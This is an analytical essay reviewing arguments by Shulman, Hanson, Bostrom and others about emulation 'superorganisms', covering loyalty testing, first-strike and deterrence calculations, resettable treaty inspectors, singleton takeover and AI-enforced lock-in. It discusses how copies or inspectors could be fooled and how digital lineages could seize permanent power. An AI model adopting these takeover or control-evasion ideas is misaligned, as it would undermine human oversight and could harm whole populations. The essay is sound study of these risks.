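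These figures are weak evidence of how often emulations would fail. The models in *CooperBench* date from 2025, and current ones are far more capable. More importantly, a language model in these tests gets its goal from a prompt and hasn't spent years working with colleagues. An emulation would start with human social skills, and in Shulman's scenario its owners would choose and train it for teamwork. The experiments do show that giving two copies of the same mind the same goal isn't enough to make them a good team.

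### Can copies learn without changing what they want?

Hanson suspected that Shulman thought of a mind's values as a small file, which any number of minds could easily share. He doubted that large minds work this way. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

Shulman's hourly copies don't need a separate file of values, because each one starts as a copy of the whole mind. But they don't accumulate experience. In the earlier example, an emulation that works 12 hours a day produces 8.4 units, while a machine running fresh copies produces 18. Experience would have to make the emulation more than 2.1 times as productive for it to produce more than the machine. That seems unlikely for work on standard leases but quite possible for scientific research or running a company.

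A lineage that takes its snapshots from a long-running member gets some of both, but has to keep testing that veteran's loyalty. With twenty specialties, it would need twenty veterans and would have to keep their aims aligned. This would still meet Shulman's definition of a superorganism, which requires shared aims but not identical members. Hanson's objection that one standard copy adapts poorly to varied jobs therefore applies to the simplest version of the idea. A more varied superorganism can avoid this problem, but would need more testing.

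Combining the veterans' minds would be another way to pool what they know. In *Coalescing Minds* (*International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, 2012), Sotala and Valpola proposed linking minds much as nerve fibres link the two halves of a brain. They thought a merger would need at least millions of connections; the brain's halves share 200 to 250 million fibres. Connecting emulations would require changes to software rather than surgery. But brain regions have to learn what each other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expected this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, for a living brain joined to an artificial extension.

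Sotala and Valpola saw merging partly as a solution to free-riding. People in a group often leave the work to others because their own goals differ from the group's, and merging could remove that difference. Merging could also go badly wrong. Two minds that both favour communism might merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, or an enemy might build a flawed mind and send it to join. They took from Shulman the idea that emulations willing to be deleted could speed up the research, since experimenters could try a merger on copies and discard the failures. They added that if merging brought large benefits, selection would favour emulations that didn't mind losing their separate identities.

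Sotala and Valpola left open whether a mind can pass on knowledge without passing on its preferences, which is close to Hanson's question about whether values can be separated from the rest of a mind. If a mind can pass on knowledge alone, a lineage can absorb a specialist's skills and keep its own aims. Otherwise, every merger may change what the group wants, and a lineage that merges often could drift further from its original aims than one that never merges.

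### How large would the groups grow?

Hanson observed that in both nature and business, value sharing is strong on small scales and weak on large ones. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family or a species do, and a team or firm is more united than a nation. He concluded that if emulations made value sharing more worthwhile, groups with shared values should become somewhat larger than they are now, but he saw no reason for them to encompass the world.

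Some of this pattern comes from imperfect copying, though. Parents pass on only half their genes to each child, and a growing firm has to hire strangers. Copying an emulation from a saved state removes that obstacle. In a note added to his post, Hanson conceded part of the point. Because intensive training is expensive, he wrote, all the workers who do some range of tasks may be copies of the same trained emulation. These copies would find it easier to agree on values and so would coordinate "a bit better", but he saw no particular reason why this would produce much more coordination on larger scales.

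The groups he conceded could already be very large, and one in the contract-law example has 16,000 members. Hanson's 2016 forecast has many billions of emulations, most of them copies of about a thousand people. Ten billion emulations divided among a thousand clans of copies would make ten million per clan. But these clans aren't superorganisms. Their members trust the clan more than other groups and take advice from it, but much of their loyalty goes to their work teams. Employers typically copy whole teams, whose members work, socialize and retire together.

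Hanson also attributed to Shulman a stronger claim than the paper makes. Shulman expected "superorganisms of one sort or another" to dominate an unregulated market, but there could be thousands of them. Forming a single world order would be a further step, which the superorganisms might agree to take.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, raised the question of scale again, this time for AI systems, in *What fully automated firms will look like*. The essay excludes emulations, and Patel was only 25 percent sure that it roughly described the future. He imagined Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In an ordinary firm, managers may pursue their own careers at the firm's expense. Patel argued that copies would have no such conflict, and that a central version could keep absorbing what they learned.

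Patel then applied the economist Ronald Coase's idea that firms exist because some things are cheaper to organize internally than to buy on the market. If copies make internal coordination much cheaper, firms should grow, but Patel did not think one giant firm was inevitable. Drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, Patel argued that a firm's internal plans need an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide. A firm that grows too large may lose track of what its customers want. Patel also expected a worse conflict between the AI managers, who would know everything about the business, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. The shareholders would still lack this knowledge even if copying made all the managers agree.

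Competition between lineages can preserve variety or destroy it. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's success depends on how common it is. Litigation might favour rare types. If one lineage argued half of all court cases, its rivals would have good reason to study its habits and train another lineage to beat it. Fiercer competition would then help both lineages survive, because either would do worse if it became too common.

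A single lineage could take over if one trait, such as general intelligence, cost little to run and gave it an advantage in every job and against every rival. It could fill all the specialized jobs by training its own copies for them. The first emulations seem unlikely to start with such an advantage, since no human is the best at everything. The training experiments Shulman describes could create such an advantage if their gains carried over between jobs and rivals couldn't copy them.

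## What would superorganisms do to war, treaties and the pace of takeoff?

Lineages that compete for machines and customers may also come to run countries. To show how their members' willingness to be deleted would matter in war, Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one made up of superorganisms and the other of self-concerned individuals. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants.

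If the self-concerned power attacks, each of its inhabitants faces a 90 percent chance of death. Superorganisms that attack lose the same share of their members, but Shulman argued that this would be no worse for them than "the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs". The survivors use the spoils of war to build new hardware and run new copies on it.

Growing back from a tenth of the original size requires about 3.3 doublings. How long that takes depends on which of Hanson's growth estimates is right.

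| Share of attacker destroyed | Doublings to recover | If hardware doubles every 2 weeks | If it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 3.3 | 7 weeks | 5 years |
| 99 percent | 6.6 | 13 weeks | 10 years |
| 99.9 percent | 10 | 20 weeks | 15 years |

If retaliation leaves a hundredth as many survivors, recovery takes only three times as long. But these figures hold only if the survivors' factories keep doubling at the old rate. A strike on the few plants that make chips could delay the attacker's recovery far more than a strike on its population.

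Hanson, replying on Overcoming Bias, quoted the war case as an example of the gains from coordination. But a country of self-concerned members could coordinate the same attack if its generals obeyed orders. The superorganism and the country differ in what their members count as a loss, and that may depend more on backups than on devotion. A selfish emulation that considers being restarted from last night's backup survival would lose a day, plus the wait for new hardware. A country of such emulations might be almost as hard to deter, provided they trusted someone to restart them. Bostrom made this broader point in a 2014 book on superintelligence, writing that killing nine-tenths of a digital population is a weak threat if backups can bring them back.

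Two superorganisms facing each other would be in an even worse position. Suppose each thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the other will strike within the year. By waiting, a group loses on average 1 percent of everything it hopes to achieve, while by striking first it loses seven weeks. If the group expects to last more than about 13 years and values every week equally, it does better by striking. This calculation ignores the chance that the attack fails and any value the group places on the lives it would end.

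### Could anything deter a superorganism?

The war case is artificial because it includes only two powers. With three equal powers, an attacker that loses nine-tenths of its hardware returns to its old size in seven weeks, but by then the power that stayed out has grown tenfold. If both keep doubling at the same rate, the attacker remains a tenth of its rival's size, apart from whatever it seized, and a strike that destroys an enemy completely leaves little to seize.

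Threatening the saved states looks less promising, because snapshots are easy to copy and hide. If retaliation has a 90 percent chance of destroying each vault, it has a 12 percent chance of destroying all of 20 vaults and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of destroying all of 100. These odds assume that the vaults fail independently, but a computer attack that exploits a shared flaw could reach every vault at once. Copies also share their weaknesses, so an enemy that steals one snapshot can test deceptions on it until one works, then use that deception on the whole army.

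Whether an enemy can deter a superorganism with threats depends on what the superorganism values. Shulman's soldier is willing to die for her country any number of times. But if that country contains ten million biological humans, who have no backups, losing nine million of them would defeat her purpose. A lineage that cares only about some distant goal has less to lose. So I expect deterrence would work against some superorganisms, though their enemies would need to know what they valued most, and the superorganisms would have strong reason to hide it.

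Shulman has continued to worry about how AI in general could affect deterrence. In a 2024 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he listed the undermining of nuclear deterrence among the threats that arise once AI can automate its own improvement.

### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Copies might also make arms treaties easier to keep. Two states that distrust each other could both gain from banning a dangerous technology, but neither will stop developing it without a way to check on the other. But inspectors able to find a secret weapons plant will also learn where to aim missiles.

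Shulman proposed joint inspection teams of copies from each state's ruling lineage. Each team would run inside a publicly readable program that protected it from tampering. All its members would examine the same sensor feeds, and each could alert the outside world independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The team would regularly return to a saved state, so that no inspector took secrets home.

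This requires little trust between the states. Each has to trust only its own copies, since any one of them can raise the alarm. If the routine report is always the same word, sent at a fixed time, an inspector can leak information only by raising a false alarm, which everyone would see.

Such inspections work only if both states can trust the hardware, though. If an inspector from country A runs on a machine in country B, and B controls the chips, B could feed the inspector false images, or secretly copy it and experiment until it found something that fooled it. Publishing the program doesn't help if the chips do something else. B also has to be sure that the reset really happens and that no second copy of the inspector's memories survives. Both states therefore need machines that neither can subvert, and they would probably have to build them together before they could rely on the inspectors.

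A must also be able to tell from its loyalty tests that its copies will still report honestly after B has shown them things the tests didn't cover. Frequent resets limit how far the copies can drift, but they don't protect against an argument or a bribe that wins a copy over before its next reset.

Bostrom pointed out that much of what a treaty bans might leave little physical trace, since a weapons project could consist of digital minds working on an ordinary-looking computer. A leader could also order subordinates to cheat, erase the memory of doing so, and then pass a lie detector test. Bostrom suggested that states might commit to testing key officials regularly, but they would have to start before anyone had arranged to cheat this way.

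Even if the parties to a treaty could inspect each other perfectly, they would still have to agree on terms. Bostrom gives the example of two people who could share a dollar but get nothing because each insists on sixty cents. Digital minds might be able to commit irrevocably to a demand. The first to do so could then insist on 99 percent, leaving the other to choose between 1 percent and nothing.

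A treaty also needs a way to stop violators. Threats of retaliation would work poorly against a violator that would tolerate losing most of its members, so inspectors would have to catch violations early and someone would need enough force to end them. Bostrom argued that an agency able to enforce a treaty covering rival states' vital security interests would in effect be a singleton. Shulman also expected joint inspection, extended to many superorganisms, to produce a singleton.

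Shulman later applied some of this to AI systems that aren't emulations. In the interview with Wiblin, he suggested that AI could be more transparent than people, so parties could prove to one another how a system works. In an interview with Patel, he said that mutual transparency would let states respond to each other's conduct over many rounds instead of gambling on a single decision.

### Which kind of takeoff?

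A takeoff can be a jump in economic growth, in the capability of machine minds, or in one group's power. Shulman took the idea of an economy that doubles weekly from Hanson. Growth alone doesn't concentrate power, because if every lineage grows at the same rate, each keeps its share.

Shulman's addition on capability was the training experiments. Bostrom had already described an emulation that finds ways to raise its own intelligence, uses the gain to raise it further, and imposes its values on the world. Shulman cited that scenario, but the argument for superorganisms doesn't need it, because emulations with ordinary human intelligence could staff a government that nobody can overthrow.

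The paper is therefore mainly about takeoff as a concentration of power, which could happen without the other two kinds. States might form a singleton by treaty even if their economies took 18 months to double. Fast growth also wouldn't guarantee concentration, since an economy that doubled every two weeks might stay divided among a thousand clans.

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson connected the paper to his older dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute. The institute expected a single powerful mind to rule the world soon, mainly because it thought someone would design a program that quickly grew from very stupid to extremely clever. Hanson read Shulman's paper as an "auxiliary argument" that emulations would also lead to one or a few such powers. He feared that the institute's interest in "making a god to rule us all (well)" had distracted Shulman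 from how emulations would really live.

Shulman partly supports Hanson at the end of his paper, where he writes that emulations able to create a singleton would plausibly try to. But a singleton could be a coalition of lineages that inspect each other, or a world democracy, rather than one mind.

### One danger grows and another shrinks

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Shulman considered two such risks from emulations. A singleton with bad values could take over, or unrestrained competition could gradually remove happiness, humour and even consciousness from the population. He concluded that superorganisms raise the first risk and lower the second, because they make any kind of singleton easier to form.

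The first danger comes from filling the army, the police and the bureaucracy with billions of copies of one carefully tested emulation, perhaps one for every other resident. These copies could suppress weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution, but they could equally well maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

In the interview with Patel, Shulman said such a force would remove an old check on governments. Even a dictator needs a supporting coalition, and soldiers drawn from the wider population may refuse to shoot protesters. If a ruler can determine the loyalties of the armed forces, public opinion matters much less. Shulman added that a democracy can't last indefinitely if one election in 50 produces a dictator who programs AI police to enforce the regime forever. At those odds, the chance of this happening within 100 elections is 87 percent. The researcher Tom Davidson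 discusses a related worry in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He distinguishes AI systems loyal to one leader from those with secret loyalties, and both from cases where a small group has exclusive access to the strongest systems.

The second danger is that competition at the subsistence wage pushes every lineage to adopt any change that raises output, even one that might cause insanity or alter its members' values. Suppose each change adds 5 percent to output and has a 1 percent chance of destroying something worth keeping, so that each looks like a good bet on its own. After 100 changes, a lineage that accepted them all would be about 130 times as productive as one that refused them, but there would be a 63 percent chance that it had lost something worth keeping.

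Shulman saw the same pressure in space. He drew on Hanson's idea that competing colonists might "burn the cosmic commons", evolving to use nearly all the resources they find to spread faster. A singleton could prevent this, but only if it formed before the colonists were too far apart to coordinate.

Shulman did not estimate the probability of either danger. Making a singleton more likely is an improvement only if a singleton is less likely to turn out badly than continued competition, or if its failures would be milder, and neither is obvious. A permanent totalitarian state might be worse than a chaotic market in which some people live well.

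Shulman advised choosing, testing and cultivating the first emulations with care and steering their character "in benevolent directions". If they then formed the superorganisms and eventually the singleton, more of what humans value would survive. This seems sensible, but the people who fund the first emulations will want productive workers, and the methods that make emulations benevolent can also make them loyal to a general. Shulman also warned that competition might make emulations quite inhuman before they could coordinate, so even good early choices might not last.

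### Buying time with a lead

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, an undated talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon asked whether emulation could make it safer to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. She saw emulation as an unstable stage. Emulated researchers could design AGI faster than human ones, and a single clan might take over by economic means or by hacking, and then invent something more powerful.

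Salamon described the stable outcomes as extinction, totalitarianism, and a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Business as usual isn't stable, so the question is whether passing through emulation improves the odds of the better outcomes, and she thought it probably would.

One reason is lead time. Salamon put the American lead in building the atomic bomb at four years. If the leader in a similar race had emulations that ran at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures. The leader could also test and restart the same emulated person repeatedly and place copies in tightly controlled roles, though Salamon noted that moral objections might rule this out.

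A power with a lead might use it to disarm its rivals, as in the war case, or to proceed carefully, as in the talk. Emulation itself doesn't determine which. The leader's researchers could also spend their four thousand years building something dangerous. Bostrom later suggested that a second technological transition, such as emulations inventing self-improving AI, might turn a lead of a few days into permanent dominance, unless spying and imitation sped up as much as research did.

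Salamon was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation depends on hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in each would also speed up AI modelled on the brain. She concluded only that accelerating emulation was worth investigating.

### Institutions that last for millions of years

Bostrom broadened the idea of a superorganism, arguing that its members don't have to be copies of one person as long as they are all fully committed to a common goal. Anyone who could give many digital minds the same goal could build one. Bostrom also thought that superorganisms would have their greatest advantage where the law forbids deleting emulations against their will, because their rivals would have to keep paying for obsolete workers who refused to be deleted.

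In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman asked how long an organization built from such minds could keep its values. They focused on newly designed AGI, which they expected to arrive before emulations and to give its designers more control. They cited Shulman's 2010 paper and Hanson's reply on the question of whether modified emulations or strict institutions could overcome the selfishness and value drift of human copies.

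Finnveden and colleagues started roughly where Shulman's 2010 paper ended, with an institution that already dominates the world economically and militarily. Past regimes fell to invasion, succession struggles and new technology that favoured different values. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its digital officials wouldn't have to die. But longevity alone may add little to a regime's stability, and loyal enforcers probably matter more. Finnveden and colleagues mentioned an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing.

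Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest keeping some experienced workers but having less experienced copies supervise them, so that workers can learn without their values drifting. A researcher might spend years on a problem while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each new design. For important decisions, the institution could start many copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the evidence, and see whether they agreed.

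Voting among copies can remove random errors. If each of 11 copies has an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong about six times in a million. But if a persuasive argument misleads every copy in the same way, they will all vote for the same wrong answer. Finnveden and colleagues recommended using voting only to counter drift that is effectively random, and relied on supervision and direct inspection of the systems' reasoning for other kinds of drift.

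They also estimated the cost of watching everyone. Enough computing power to match a human brain rented for about $10 an hour in 2022, or $88,000 a year for each person watched around the clock. At the historical rates of price decline they cited, that would fall to between $300 and $15,000 after a decade. Watching emulations one to one would be harder to afford, since a watcher that runs as fast as the emulation it watches needs as much hardware. But they thought a dominant institution could probably manage with less surveillance, mainly by controlling powerful weapons and unauthorized space travel.

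They thought it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They were especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stagnate. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they thought it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments supported at least a 20 percent probability that this is feasible. They were less sure about aligning AI systems with the institution's goals than about storing information or surviving disasters, and they worried that a hack might do more damage in a highly centralized world.

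Finnveden and colleagues estimated what is possible and did not predict that anyone would build such an institution. They warned that resetting and testing human minds in these ways would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might deserve moral consideration too. They also saw good uses for stability, such as protecting democratic voting from everything except the voters' own decisions. But an institution determined never to change could ban any line of thought that made its officials doubt its founding values, so even incoherent values could last for millions of years.
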